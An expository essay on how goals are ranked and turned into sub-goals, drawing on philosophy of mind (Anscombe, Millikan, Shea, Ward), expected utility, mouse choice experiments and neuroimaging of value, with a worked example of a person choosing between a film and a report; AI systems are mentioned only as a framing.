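# Conflicting goals, means-end inference, and how goals are attributed to trained AI systems

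## Goals as representations that tell a system what to do

A goal is an outcome that some state inside an agent directs the agent to bring about. People and many other animals rank conflicting goals, pursuing one while postponing or abandoning the others. They also combine a goal with a belief about what would bring it about to infer a further thing to do. Philosophers of mind and psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for these two operations to describe humans and other animals. Researchers now apply it to AI systems that learned their behaviour, though they disagree about whether such systems have goals at all.

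Suppose Ana wants to see a film tonight and also wants to finish a report that is due in the morning. The last showing starts at eight and the report will take the whole evening, so she cannot do both. Ana believes that the film starts at eight, that a bus stops outside the cinema, and that the report still lacks two sections. Each of these beliefs is true or false, but her desires are neither. Her desire to see the film will be satisfied if she sees it and will stay unsatisfied if she does not.

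Ana has to decide which desire to act on. If she chooses the film, she also has to work out how to get there, and her belief about the bus then gives her a new goal, catching it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, distinguishes these two abilities. The first is prioritizing among conflicting goals, which many organisms can do, often based on the strength of each desire (how much weight it carries against the others). The second is reasoning that since C is the thing to bring about, and C is likely if B, B is the thing to bring about.

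A final goal is one that an agent holds for its own sake. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often call it a "terminal goal". A sub-goal, or instrumental goal, is one that an agent holds because she believes it will help achieve another goal. Ana wants to see the film for its own sake, but she wants to catch the bus only because it would take her there. She may want to finish the report because she cares about it or only because she wants to keep her job, and she might type the same sentences in either case.

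### Direction of fit

The usual way of telling beliefs from desires goes back to an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and lists what the basket contains. The two lists may match word for word, but they differ in what has to change when list and basket disagree. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper has to change the contents of the basket. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) retells the story with a single grocery list that can serve as an inventory or as a shopping list. The list is descriptive when used as an inventory, so any mismatch is an error in the list, but it is directive when used for shopping, so the error is in the contents of the bag.

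Philosophers now call this difference "direction of fit". Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, credits John Searle with spreading the idea through the philosophy of mind and language, and quotes his example of Cinderella and the prince. Cinderella, shopping for shoes, takes her foot as given and looks for a shoe to fit it, while the prince takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Ana's belief about the starting time works like the detective's list, so if the film starts at seven, she should change the belief. But if she misses the film, saying that her desire was mistaken would not fix the problem.

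Searle also distinguished desires from intentions, although both have the same direction of fit. A desire for a glass of water is satisfied however the person gets it, but an intention must cause its own fulfilment. If someone intends to lift their arm and another person hoists it with a rope and pulley, the intention has not been carried out.

Kissine thinks the idea of fit is more obscure than it looks. Suppose one person wants it to rain tomorrow, another believes it will, and the day stays dry. In both cases, the world did not match the state of mind. Searle places the "responsibility" for the mismatch on the believer in the case of the belief, and on the world in the case of the desire. But this is a metaphor, and Kissine objects that it leaves the difference between the two states unexplained.

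One way to replace the metaphor is to ask what each kind of state is for. Millikan does this with a notion of function taken from biology. A thing's function, roughly, is the effect that explains why things of its type keep being reproduced. A directive representation has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it to produce the condition it represents. A descriptive representation represents a condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to do their own work in the normal way. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

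This account also treats a desire for rain tomorrow as directive, although Millikan allows that the person's own mechanisms may be unable to produce rain. She also allows that most desires may never be satisfied, since functions often go unperformed. The systems that make and use desires survived and spread because desires sometimes moved their owners to fulfil them, and that history fixes what a desire is for even when it goes unfulfilled.

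### States that describe and direct at once

Some representations both describe the world and direct behavior. When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks running. The call directs them, with a content something like "come here now and eat". It also describes, with a content something like "here's food now", because it does its job properly only if there is food where the hen is. Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Another of her examples is the honeybee's dance, which indicates both where the nectar is and where to fly.

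A pushmi-pullyu representation is simpler than a belief joined to a desire. On Millikan's account, the hen's food call directly prompts the chick to go where the hen has found food, without the chick forming a belief that food is there, retrieving a desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion from the two. Purely descriptive states, which represent facts, and purely directive states, which represent goals, are of no use until they are combined. An animal that keeps its facts and goals in separate states must therefore already be capable of practical inference, the step that combines them. Ana can remember a bus route she has no present use for and want things she does not yet know how to get, but a creature guided only by food calls could do neither.

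Millikan suspects that human intentions are pushmi-pullyu states too. Once Ana has decided to go to the cinema, her intention directs her there and also records where she will be at eight, so she can consult it when a friend proposes dinner. Recording the same fact in a second representation would waste space. The descriptive and directive contents of her intention are the same, unlike those of the hen's call.

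Shea draws a similar distinction by asking what explains a system's success. His theory starts from outcomes that a system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or the organism's own persistence has stabilised. Some internal component correlates with a condition in the world, and the correlation helps explain how the system achieves those outcomes. The component's content is directive if the explanation depends on the component bringing the condition about, in which case activating it would be pointless if the condition already held. The content is descriptive if the explanation requires only that the condition holds when the component is active, whether or not the component caused it.

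A single state can have both directive and descriptive content. The motor command that raises a person's right arm has directive content because it produces the movement. Other motor systems respond to the same command by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis before any sensory feedback arrives, which keeps the body upright only because the arm is about to rise. Any other reliable sign of a rising arm would have worked as well for keeping the body upright, so the command also has descriptive content.

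Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, raises a harder case to classify: a state that favours an action might instruct the system to perform it, or might describe the action as having a certain value. Ana's pull towards the cinema could mean "go" or "going would be worth a good deal", and it is not obvious what determines which. Butlin argues that the liberal view of directive content, which might seem like the default, has weaker support than it first appears to, and that there are good reasons for a stricter view.

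### Ward's test for directive representation

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, starts from Butlin's definitions. Descriptive representations purport to say how things are and can be true or false, while directive representations tell the systems that use them what to do and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Ward then asks what a state that shapes a system's behavior must do to count as a representation at all, since most such states look like ordinary causes. The philosopher William Ramsey had called the general demand for such an account the "job description challenge", but he and those who took it up worked almost entirely with states that carry information about the world.

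An account of representations that tell a system what to do must exclude states that merely cause something to happen. When a motoneuron (a neuron in the spinal cord that connects to a muscle) fires, the muscle becomes more likely to contract. Ward calls the firing a "trigger", a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour, and denies that it represents the command "contract". She takes a second example from the philosopher Carolyn Price. The heart's squeezing makes the blood carry oxygen round the body, but it would be strange to say that the heart orders the blood to do so.

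To apply Ward's test, one takes a state that shapes behaviour and identifies the outcome it contributes to. The contribution must be specific, meaning roughly that fine-grained changes in the state would produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum, for example, keep the body balanced during a throw, but they do so during almost any action, so they fail this requirement and do not count as representations of throwing. One then asks whether the state could bring about the outcome through different behaviours. If it could, it is a directive representation of that outcome, and if it can work through only one behaviour, it is a trigger.

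Activity in a monkey's premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements, can pass this test because the same state leads to grasping with different fingers and from different starting positions, with adjustments for slippery or awkwardly shaped objects. Ana's desire to see the film passes easily, since it could lead her to take a bus, take a taxi or walk to the cinema. The test concerns what the state could do, so the desire would still pass if she took the bus every time, provided that she would have looked for a taxi if the bus had been cancelled.

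Ward argues for the test by considering what describing a state as a representation helps to explain. She follows a view of perception that connects representation with constancy. A perceptual system can represent an object as being the same size while the object comes closer and its effect on the eye changes. With states that direct action, the outcome stays constant while the behaviour needed to reach it varies. Ana's goal explains why quite different movements, on different evenings, would all end at the cinema, and a list of the muscle movements would not explain this. If a state produces the same behaviour every time, a causal explanation already covers its contribution, and adding that the state "represents" something explains nothing more.

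The rival account that Ward discusses at most length, published by Price in 2001, also requires variation, but in something different. On one reading of Price, the purpose that a movement serves must vary. Someone may raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes, so we have to know which goal the movement served to see why it was appropriate on a given occasion. The blood's movement always has the same function, and we can explain it without attributing a goal to the heart. Ward replies with the example of a bacterium whose flagellum, a whip-like tail, makes the same movements to escape danger, find food and approach light. On this reading, representations would have to control those movements, however simple the bacterium's insides.

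Price may have meant something more demanding, that different internal states must prompt the movement when it serves different purposes. That would resolve the case of the bacterium, but not another of Price's examples, a navigational system that returns an animal to its birthplace to mate. Price holds that this system has no goal that needs representing, because its movements always have the same function. Ward asks the reader to suppose that one state in the system produces swimming in water and flying in the air, always towards home. Crediting that state with a goal would help to explain how the animal manages to return. She also sees no reason why the status of one state should depend on whether other states can cause the same movement. The example supports Ward's view, because if Price were right, an agent with a single fixed purpose could not represent that purpose, however resourcefully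 it pursued it.

Ward's own test depends on counting behaviours, but it is unclear how finely to distinguish them. A motoneuron meets its muscle at several junctions and could cause a contraction by releasing its chemical signal at different ones. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If these count as different behaviours, the motoneuron and the heart pass the test after all.

Ward sketches two replies. The first is that the explanatory context might settle what counts as a different behaviour. Most scientists who study muscle contraction, for example, have no reason to care which junction released the signal. But a state would then be a representation relative to one line of inquiry and perhaps not to another. The second is that two behaviours might count as different only when the system that uses the state treats them as different, although Ward concedes that this could turn out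 to be circular or raise the counting problem again. She points out that accounts of perception based on constancy have the same trouble, since an object seen from a millimetre further away is, strictly, a different stimulus. Neither reply solves the problem, so the border between triggers and directive representations stays vague.

Shea had already rejected the idea that directive content requires this kind of flexibility. He objected that, on Price's account, motor programs would have no content when the system can produce the movement in only one way, even though they are important in explaining behaviour. The same objection applies to Ward wherever a motor program has only one way of producing its movement. She accepts that her test would rule out many states that neuroscientists now call representations, and she counts this as a merit because she thinks they use the word too freely.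 The dispute makes little difference for goals like Ana's. A desire that can lead her to take a bus, take a taxi or walk is flexible enough for Ward, and it plays the role in producing the outcome that Shea requires.

### Two views of what having a goal requires

Ward and Shea both look for goals in a system's internal states, but philosophers disagree about whether having a goal depends on such states. Interpretationism is the view that a system has the goals that best make sense of its pattern of behaviour. On this view, Ana wants to see the film if that desire makes the best sense of what she does across a range of circumstances, however the states in her head are arranged.

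Representational realism is the view that a system has a goal only if an internal state that represents that goal helps to produce its behaviour. On this view, Ana could behave exactly like someone who wants to see the film and still lack the desire, if no internal state that represents seeing the film helped to produce her behaviour.

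## Ranking conflicting goals by strength and likelihood of success

On either view, Ana has two goals tonight and time for only one. One simple rule is to multiply each goal's strength by its success likelihood, which is how probable she thinks it is that pursuing the goal will achieve it. She then pursues the goal with the higher product.

Suppose Ana wants to finish the report more than she wants to see the film, and that the strengths of the two desires are 10 and 6. The bus is usually on time and the cinema is seldom full, so she thinks she has a 0.9 chance of seeing the film if she sets out for it. The report is less certain. Two sections are still missing, and she gives herself only a 0.4 chance of finishing them by morning, even if she works all evening. Her scores are:

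- film: 6 × 0.9 = 5.4
- report: 10 × 0.4 = 4.0

Ana goes to the film because, although her desire to finish the report is about 1.7 times as strong, she is 2.25 times as likely to succeed in seeing the film. She would stay at home if she thought her chance of finishing was above 0.54, or if her desire to finish had a strength above 13.5.

### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that the two goals are mutually exclusive, that failure scores zero, and that neither outcome will happen unless Ana pursues it. Dropping any of these assumptions can change the scores.

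Suppose a colleague would finish the report with probability 0.3 if Ana went out. Staying in would then raise the chance of a finished report only from 0.3 to 0.4, so her evening's work would be worth 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 and not 4.0. The general form of the rule credits a goal only with the difference that trying makes:

score = strength × (probability if tried − probability if not tried)

Comparing Ana's total expected gain from each action gives the same answer. If she goes to the cinema, she has a 0.9 chance of achieving a goal worth 6 and a 0.3 chance of still finishing the report, which is worth 10, so her expected gain is 8.4. If she stays in, she has only a 0.4 chance of finishing the report, so her expected gain is 4.0. The difference of 4.4 equals the difference between the two scores, 5.4 and 1.0. With more than two goals, the formula still works if her chance of achieving each neglected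 goal is the same whichever other goal she pursues. Otherwise, she has to add up the expected gains from each action across all her goals.

The correction can also reverse the choice. If there were no helpful colleague but the cinema might add a midnight showing, Ana would have a 0.5 chance of seeing the film even after an evening's work. Going out at eight would add only 0.4 to her chance, so the film's score would fall to 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, below the report's 4.0.

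Failure may also have negative value. If an unfinished report would earn Ana a reprimand that she counts as −5, finishing it makes a difference of 15, from −5 to 10. The report then scores 15 × 0.4 = 6.0, which is higher than the film's score. Strength in the formula therefore has to measure how much better success would be than failure, not only how good success would be.

Even the general form leaves out some of what people weigh. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a short review of research on choice, defines value as a combination of a reward's size, its probability, the delay before it arrives, and the effort of getting it. If Ana dreads an evening of writing, she has to subtract something from the report's score.

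### Expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of rational choice under uncertainty, covers options with any number of possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the agent prefers it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Ana's original scores are expected utilities in the special case where each option has one outcome with nonzero utility and one with zero utility. The corrections for the colleague, the midnight showing and the reprimand all come from adding outcomes that the original scores left out.

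Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes two ways of using this idea. Economists take a person's preferences between pairs of options and, if the preferences are consistent enough, summarise them with a utility function. The person then behaves as if maximising expected utility, whatever mental process produces their choices. Many neuroscientists make the stronger claim that the brain represents the value of each option on a single scale and that this representation causes the choice. The economists' version is enough for an interpretationist about goals, who needs only a pattern in behaviour, while a representational realist would want evidence for the stronger claim.

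### From an order to a scale

We have not yet explained where Ana's 10 and 6 come from. Suppose she can only rank the outcomes, with a finished report first, the film second and neither of them last. This ranking is ordinal, meaning it shows which of two outcomes she prefers but not by how much. Strengths of 10 and 6 fit the ranking, but so do 10 and 2. With a strength of 2, the film would score 1.8, below the report's 4.0. Ordinal strength is enough for her to choose when the goal she wants more is at least as likely to succeed as the other. If it is less likely to succeed, as the report is tonight, she also needs to know how much more she wants it.

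The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a numerical scale of utility from choices between lotteries. Suppose Ana's best outcome, the finished report, is set at 10 and her worst, getting neither the report nor the film, at 0. She can choose either the film for certain or a lottery that delivers the report with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the film when it is close to 0. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.6, the film's utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A 0.9 chance of the film is therefore worth as much to her as a 0.54 chance of the finished report. An evening's work gives her only a 0.4 chance of finishing the report, so she goes out.

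The method works only if her preferences meet four conditions. She must be able to compare any two options, and her preferences must not run in a circle. Continuity requires some probability at which she is indifferent between the film and the lottery. Independence requires that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third thing. These conditions fix her utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

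The simple product is reliable only when failure has a utility of zero, but the zero point can be moved freely. Subtracting 3 from each of Ana's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it gives the film a utility of 3, the report 7 and failure −3. Multiplying only the successes by their probabilities then gives 2.7 for the film and 2.8 for the report, which reverses the ranking. Including the failures gives 2.4 and 1.0, so the film still ranks higher by 1.4, as before.

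The resulting numbers measure how Ana trades one outcome against another under risk, which is all the rule requires. They need not match how intensely she feels. A person who dislikes gambling will demand a high *p* before giving up a guaranteed film, which raises the film's utility even if she wants it no more than anyone else does.

### Rival rules on the same evening

Some people settle such conflicts without weighing the goals against each other. If Ana always puts work before pleasure, she stays at home with a 0.4 chance of finishing the report, and would do so even with a 0.01 chance. She would take any chance of finishing it over the film, however small. Her preferences therefore violate continuity, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method cannot give the film a number between the other two outcomes on her scale.

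She would also stay in tonight if she followed her strongest desire regardless of the odds. But if she came to want the film with a strength of 12, she would go to the cinema under this policy, whereas she would stay at her desk if she put work first. Ignoring the odds is hard to defend, since she would then spend the evening on a report even if she was almost certain not to finish it.

Psychologists have found that people often use shortcuts that take the odds into account without multiplying. In the priority heuristic, which Sripada describes, a person compares the options on the most important attribute, stops if the difference is large enough, and otherwise moves on to the next. If Ana looks at strength first and treats a gap of 3 as large enough, she stays in. If she requires a gap of 5, she moves on to likelihood and goes to the film. In elimination by aspects, a person drops every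 option that lacks some crucial feature. If Ana insists on a better than even chance of success, she drops the report at once.

Sripada argues that value still matters, because people learn from experience which shortcut works best for which kind of problem, weighing accuracy against time and effort. He cites experiments by Lieder and Griffiths that supported a model of this kind over three simpler ones. But he concedes that a person using a shortcut does not choose among the options directly by their value. So if Ana follows the priority heuristic tonight, she has no overall score for the film or the report, even if scores of another kind once led her to adopt the heuristic.

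Logicians working on AI have represented conflicting desires without numbers. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, treats a desire as a default, a rule whose conclusion an agent adopts unless something blocks it. Beliefs can also be defaults, and they take precedence over desires, so a hiker who believes the rain will soak him cannot conclude that he will stay dry just because he wants to. When desires conflict, the logic generates several "extensions", each a consistent set of conclusions the agent could adopt. Thomason's wet hiker wants to change into dry clothes, but he would have to walk home to do so, and he does not want to walk for an extra two hours. In one extension he takes the long walk and gets dry, and in another he avoids the walk and stays wet.

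For Ana, one extension contains the film and the other contains the report, but neither contains both. They are equally reasonable as far as the logic goes. Thomason thinks a logic should make such alternatives apparent, and he leaves the choice between them to numerical utilities.

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, build an order of preference into an agent's rules. In their example, Alice would most like to spend Saturday visiting John, then visiting her parents, then watching a movie at home. If she believes that John is away, she forms the intention to visit her parents. She does the same if a law forbids visiting John and she is unwilling to break it. When two of her rules conflict, a "superiority relation" determines which one prevails, and if she has no preference between them, neither produces a preferred outcome. The paper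 includes a proof that an agent can work out its goals and intentions in time that grows linearly with the size of the problem.

Someone using a list like Alice's moves on to a lower-ranked goal only if she believes she cannot achieve the higher one. If Ana ranks the report above the film, she will therefore stay with the report even if she has only a 0.4 chance of finishing it. The table shows how a better chance of finishing the report, or a stronger desire to see the film, affects her choice under each rule.

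| Rule | Tonight | Chance of finishing rises to 0.6 | Strength of film rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength × likelihood | Film (5.4 to 4.0) | Report (6.0 to 5.4) | Film (10.8 to 4.0) |
| Work before pleasure | Report | Report | Report |
| Strongest desire | Report | Report | Film |
| Thomason's defaults | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Governatori and colleagues, report listed first | Report | Report | Report, unless she reorders the list |

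### Desire as anticipated pleasure

The rule leaves open what a goal's strength is in a person's mind. In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers argues that valence (pleasure or displeasure) is involved in nearly all decision making. When people consider an option, they imagine doing it, and the brain's valuation systems respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how they represent the outcome. On this account, to desire something is to represent it as pleasant.

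If Carruthers is right, Ana's 6 and 10 stand for how much pleasure she takes in imagining herself at the cinema and in imagining the report done. Imagining the report done could please her even if she hates writing it, since Carruthers counts the pleasure of finishing an onerous task as genuine. She also doesn't have to notice the pleasure, because he thinks it can be unconscious, like the reward signals the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat.

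Carruthers also thinks that desires can be correct or incorrect, whereas the usual view is that they can only be satisfied or unsatisfied. He thinks pleasure represents how good something is for an organism in evolutionary terms, so a desire can misrepresent its object, much as a belief can. Desires feed into a calculation of expected value, and only the resulting intention specifies what the person is to bring about. This is close to the second reading that Butlin raised of Ana's pull towards the cinema, on which the pull represents going as worth a good deal. Carruthers makes an exception for the urge to act that accompanies a desire, which aims at changing the world. He thinks this urge affects the decision only indirectly, through the effort and unpleasantness of resisting it.

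The strength-times-likelihood rule works whether Ana's state is an instruction to go or represents going as valuable, since either kind of state can have a numerical strength to multiply by the odds of success. But on Carruthers's account, strength would be something other than a tendency to choose, which matters for an old objection to explanations of this kind.

### Whether "the strongest desire wins" is empty

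Suppose Ana goes to the film and a friend explains that she acted on her strongest desire. If the friend's only evidence for the strength of that desire is that she went, the explanation adds nothing. Including the likelihood of success does not solve this by itself. If Ana had stayed at home, the friend could have given the report a strength of 14, for a score of 5.6, and the rule would have fitted that too. Because the rule fits whatever Ana does, it cannot explain why she did one thing and not the other.

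According to *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, economic theory derives the value of an option from a person's observable choices, so if someone chooses A over B, the economist infers that A has the higher value. Values inferred this way can summarise a set of choices, but they cannot explain any of the choices in that set.

The strength of a goal can be measured separately from the choice it is supposed to explain. *Under construction*, a review of research on the frontal lobes, describes how researchers commonly ask people to bid money for items or rate them on a scale. Newton-Fenner's *Economic value in the Brain* pooled brain-imaging studies that used a bidding method called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. A person states the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid,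 the person buys the item at that price. The bid affects whether they buy but not what they pay, so they have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them.

An experimenter could use Ana's bids on Monday to predict what she will do on Thursday. Suppose her bids for a cinema ticket and for a guaranteed finished report put the strengths of the two goals at 6 and 10, and on Thursday she says her chances of achieving them are 0.9 and 0.4. If she then stays in to write, the rule's prediction was wrong.

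A bid is still behaviour, so this reply does not provide a way to measure strength independently of what Ana does. It also assumes that her trade-offs stay the same from Monday to Thursday. But it does answer the objection that the rule could never be wrong, because a rule that uses numbers from one situation to predict choices in another can be wrong. The reply fails if someone revises the strengths after each failed prediction, because then the rule can never be wrong.

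### Hungry and thirsty mice

Another problem with always picking the highest-scoring goal is that two goals can tie. Aristotle wondered whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Richman, Ticea and colleagues studied the problem in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023).

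The researchers restricted the mice's food and water, held their heads still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from their mouths. One delivered water and the other salted liquid food. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it received. A different odour signalled that neither was available. The mice made hundreds of choices in a session and went on until they were full. The main analysis covered 15 mice in 22 sessions.

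The mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then switched suddenly. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time. The repeat rate fell as the other need grew but generally stayed above 80%. These choices did not match what the researchers would expect if a mouse satisfied one need completely before turning to the other, attended to the greater need until the two were equal and then alternated regularly, or chose at random.

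The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one significantly better than its levels of hunger and thirst did.

These results are evidence against a simple rule in which the mouse picks the highest-ranked goal afresh on each trial. Both spouts were equally easy to reach and delivered their rewards reliably, so the chances of success were about equal and the ranking should have depended on strength alone. Under this rule, the mouse should have drunk whenever it was thirstier than it was hungry, but it often kept eating. A bonus for continuing with the current goal would explain the long runs, but without some randomness, mice would then switch at a predictable level of need, and they did not. Because the experiment never made one reward less likely than the other, it provides no evidence on whether mice multiply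 strength by likelihood.

The measure of need raises the emptiness problem again. The researchers defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the amount of water it would go on to collect before it was full, and defined hunger the same way. This measure comes from later behaviour, though not from the single choice it helps to predict. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed thirst directly by using light to activate neurons that produce thirst, in ten-second bursts, in two mice that were full and two that were only hungry. The stimulation made the mice more likely to choose water, but it did not always work. When a mouse did switch, it often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

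Richman and colleagues explain these patterns with a mathematical model in which brain activity drifts over a landscape with two wells, one for seeking food and one for seeking water. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well, while eating or drinking makes the corresponding well shallower. Activity tends to stay in its current well, but random fluctuations occasionally carry it over the ridge into the other. The model implies that a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices, even if its needs have not changed, and the data were consistent with this.

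Recordings from seven mice supported the idea that a goal persists between choices. In the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse did not yet know whether any reward would be available, about 20% of the recorded neurons carried information about which reward it would choose next. So the mouse seems to already have a goal when the options appear, rather than starting to compare hunger with thirst at that point. Its needs make that goal more or less likely to change. This also solves the problem of the donkey whose hunger and thirst are exactly equal, since random fluctuations would push it towards one side.

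### A common scale in the human brain

Ana's goals differ in kind more than food and water do, but the rule requires her to compare them on one scale. Levy and Glimcher reviewed evidence for such a scale in 2012, and *The root of all value* (2014), a commentary with the same title as their paper, describes their methods and results. They focused on human studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Their claim concerned parts of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain.

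In some of the studies, people received or chose between sums of money, which were sometimes delayed or uncertain. Ten studies included other rewards, such as food and drink, avoiding pain, a good reputation, or pictures of attractive faces. Activity in the region rose and fell with how strongly people preferred the options. Levy and Glimcher also marked the point of strongest value-related activity from each of 13 studies on a single brain template. The points fell close together, even though the rewards and experimental designs differed.

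A brain region could respond to both money and food while using a different scale for each, so overlap of this kind does not establish a common scale. Levy and Glimcher therefore set a stricter test. If a person finds a sum of money and a snack equally desirable, the two should produce equal activity. Two of the studies met this standard. One used people's choices to measure how much money they would trade for time looking at attractive faces, and the other did the same for money and food, using both certain and risky options. In both, brain activity matched the exchange rate that people's choices revealed.

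Levy and Glimcher concluded that a small part of the region tracks value on a common scale. The evidence is correlational, and they acknowledged that it had gaps, since every study had used money as at least one of the rewards. According to the commentary, researchers should also study people who hold that any amount of one thing is worth more than any amount of another, as Ana would if she always put work before pleasure. Such preferences should appear as breaks in the scale, in both choices and brain activity.

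Later, *The valuation system* (2013) combined 206 fMRI studies of subjective value. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery described either on a screen or aloud. In both cases, activity in the front part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the lottery was worth to the person. A program trained to predict value from brain activity on the visual trials could also predict it on the spoken ones. A lottery's worth depends on its odds as well as its prize, so these choices are more like Ana's than choices between certain rewards are.

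Someone with a common scale could always pick the option with the highest score, but, as the 2014 commentary points out, they could also divide their time among options in proportion to their value. So none of this shows that people simply pick the highest score. Some human choices are also hard to explain with fixed scores. One example is the similarity effect, found in experiments, which Sripada illustrates with an imagined choice between two job candidates, one with a good personality and a poor work ethic and the other the reverse. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles the first would tend to take choices away from the first but leave the second's share about the same. If each candidate had one fixed score and people always picked the highest, adding a third candidate could not change which of the original two came out ahead.

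Sripada replies that people build up their valuations as their attention moves from one attribute to another. Thinking about work ethic benefits only the second candidate, while thinking about personality benefits both the first candidate and the newcomer, and those two split the choices. This reply keeps the common scale but gives up fixed scores. Ana's 5.4 and 4.0 would then be running totals that depend partly on whether she happens to be thinking about the film or her deadline.

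Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that people may often choose without computing values at all. They point to policy gradient algorithms, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act according to the rewards that follow. An agent that learned rock-paper-scissors this way would end up playing each move a third of the time, and those fractions are not estimates of what each move is worth. Sripada answers that the rewards that shaped these tendencies already put different goods on one scale, so value plays a role during learning. This is a fair defense of a common scale, but it allows that an agent may choose without comparing any scores at the moment of choice, which is when the simple rule requires a comparison.

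A person also needs to know more than a goal's score to work out how to achieve it. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, the brain must put rewards on a common scale to compare them, but it must also keep track of which reward is which. One imaging study found that a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity over the same range in the orbitofrontal cortex. An animal that knew only an option's value would not know whether to look for food or for a warm place. Likewise, a score of 5.4 puts the film ahead of the report, but Ana can work out that she needs a bus only because her goal is to see a film at a particular cinema.

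## Inferring a sub-goal from a goal and a conditional belief

Once Ana has put the film ahead of the report, she still has to get to the cinema. Her practical inference from the film to the bus has a simple pattern:

- goal: G (see the film)
- conditional belief: if M, then G (if I catch the seven o'clock bus, I will be in time for the film)
- so, sub-goal: M (catch the seven o'clock bus)

Neither the goal nor the belief would send her to the bus stop by itself.

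Modus ponens, the best-known rule of deductive reasoning, runs in the opposite direction. It derives "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". A friend who hears that Ana has caught the bus can conclude by this rule that she will be in time for the film. Ana uses the same conditional, but she starts with the goal of being in time and works back to catching the bus.

Ana's step would be a fallacy if it were an inference about facts. Suppose the friend finds her in her seat at eight and concludes that she caught the seven o'clock bus. That conclusion is doubtful because Ana may have come by taxi. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome uses this pattern, "from q and (if p then q) derive p", as his example of a fallacious rule that a person might nevertheless follow. But Ana is choosing what to do, whereas the friend is trying to work out what happened, so for Ana the taxi is only another way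 of getting there.

Anscombe gives an example of two people using the same conditionals in opposite directions. If plants are fed certain substances, they will grow spectacularly, and if the substances are in the soil, the plants will be fed them. A gardener who wants spectacular growth reasons back to putting the substances in the soil, while an observer who finds them already there reasons forward and predicts the growth. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) compares the two inferences to travelling the same road between Thebes and Athens in opposite directions.

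### Sufficient and necessary means

The bus is a sufficient means for Ana because it would get her to the film, though a taxi would too. A necessary means is one she cannot do without. If the cinema admits nobody without a ticket, buying one is necessary, but she still needs a way to get across town.

When a means is necessary, the conditional belief runs from the goal to the means instead of the reverse. "Unless I buy a ticket, I will not see the film" is equivalent to "if I see the film, I will have bought a ticket". The step from the film to the ticket then has the same form as modus ponens. According to Small, many philosophers accept only inferences to necessary means as valid. But people mostly act on sufficient means. It would be strange to call a hungry person irrational for eating a sandwich when something else would have done just as well.

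Someone might try to save the strict view by describing the goal more specifically, so that a merely sufficient means becomes a necessary one. If Ana took the bus when she could have taken a taxi, she must have had some reason, such as the fare. Her real goal was therefore to get to the film as cheaply as possible, and the bus was necessary for that goal.

In Small's view, this is unlikely to work in general, because Ana may have picked the bus for no particular reason. Even if she picked it because of the fare, she need not already have had the goal of travelling cheaply, since she could have chosen the taxi for comfort without giving up any of her goals. He also thinks the claim that Ana saw the bus as the better means risks being empty, like the claim that people always act on their strongest desire, if the only evidence for it is that she took the bus.

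He adds that a necessary means is worth taking only when it is part of a set of means that together are sufficient for the goal. Starting the car is pointless if the garage door won't open. Likewise, Ana would waste her money on a ticket if she couldn't get to the cinema.

### What the conclusion is and whether the premises compel it

Discussion of these inferences goes back to Aristotle's practical syllogism. In an example that *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) adapts from him, a person sets out to make a cloak, sees that making one requires a certain action, and resolves to do it. In at least one passage, Aristotle treats the action itself, rather than a thought about what to do, as the conclusion. The action in this example is necessary for making a cloak, but it does not follow that the premises make anyone perform it.

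The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held that they do, in a sense. In his 1963 chapter *‘Good’ and ‘Must’*, he describes a man walking to the station to meet a train. The man looks at his watch and realises he will be late unless he runs, so he runs. Von Wright builds his syllogism around necessary means because he thinks they explain more. If we know only that the man ran to catch the train, we can still ask why he did not take a taxi. The explanation is complete once we learn that there was no taxi and that only running would get him there.

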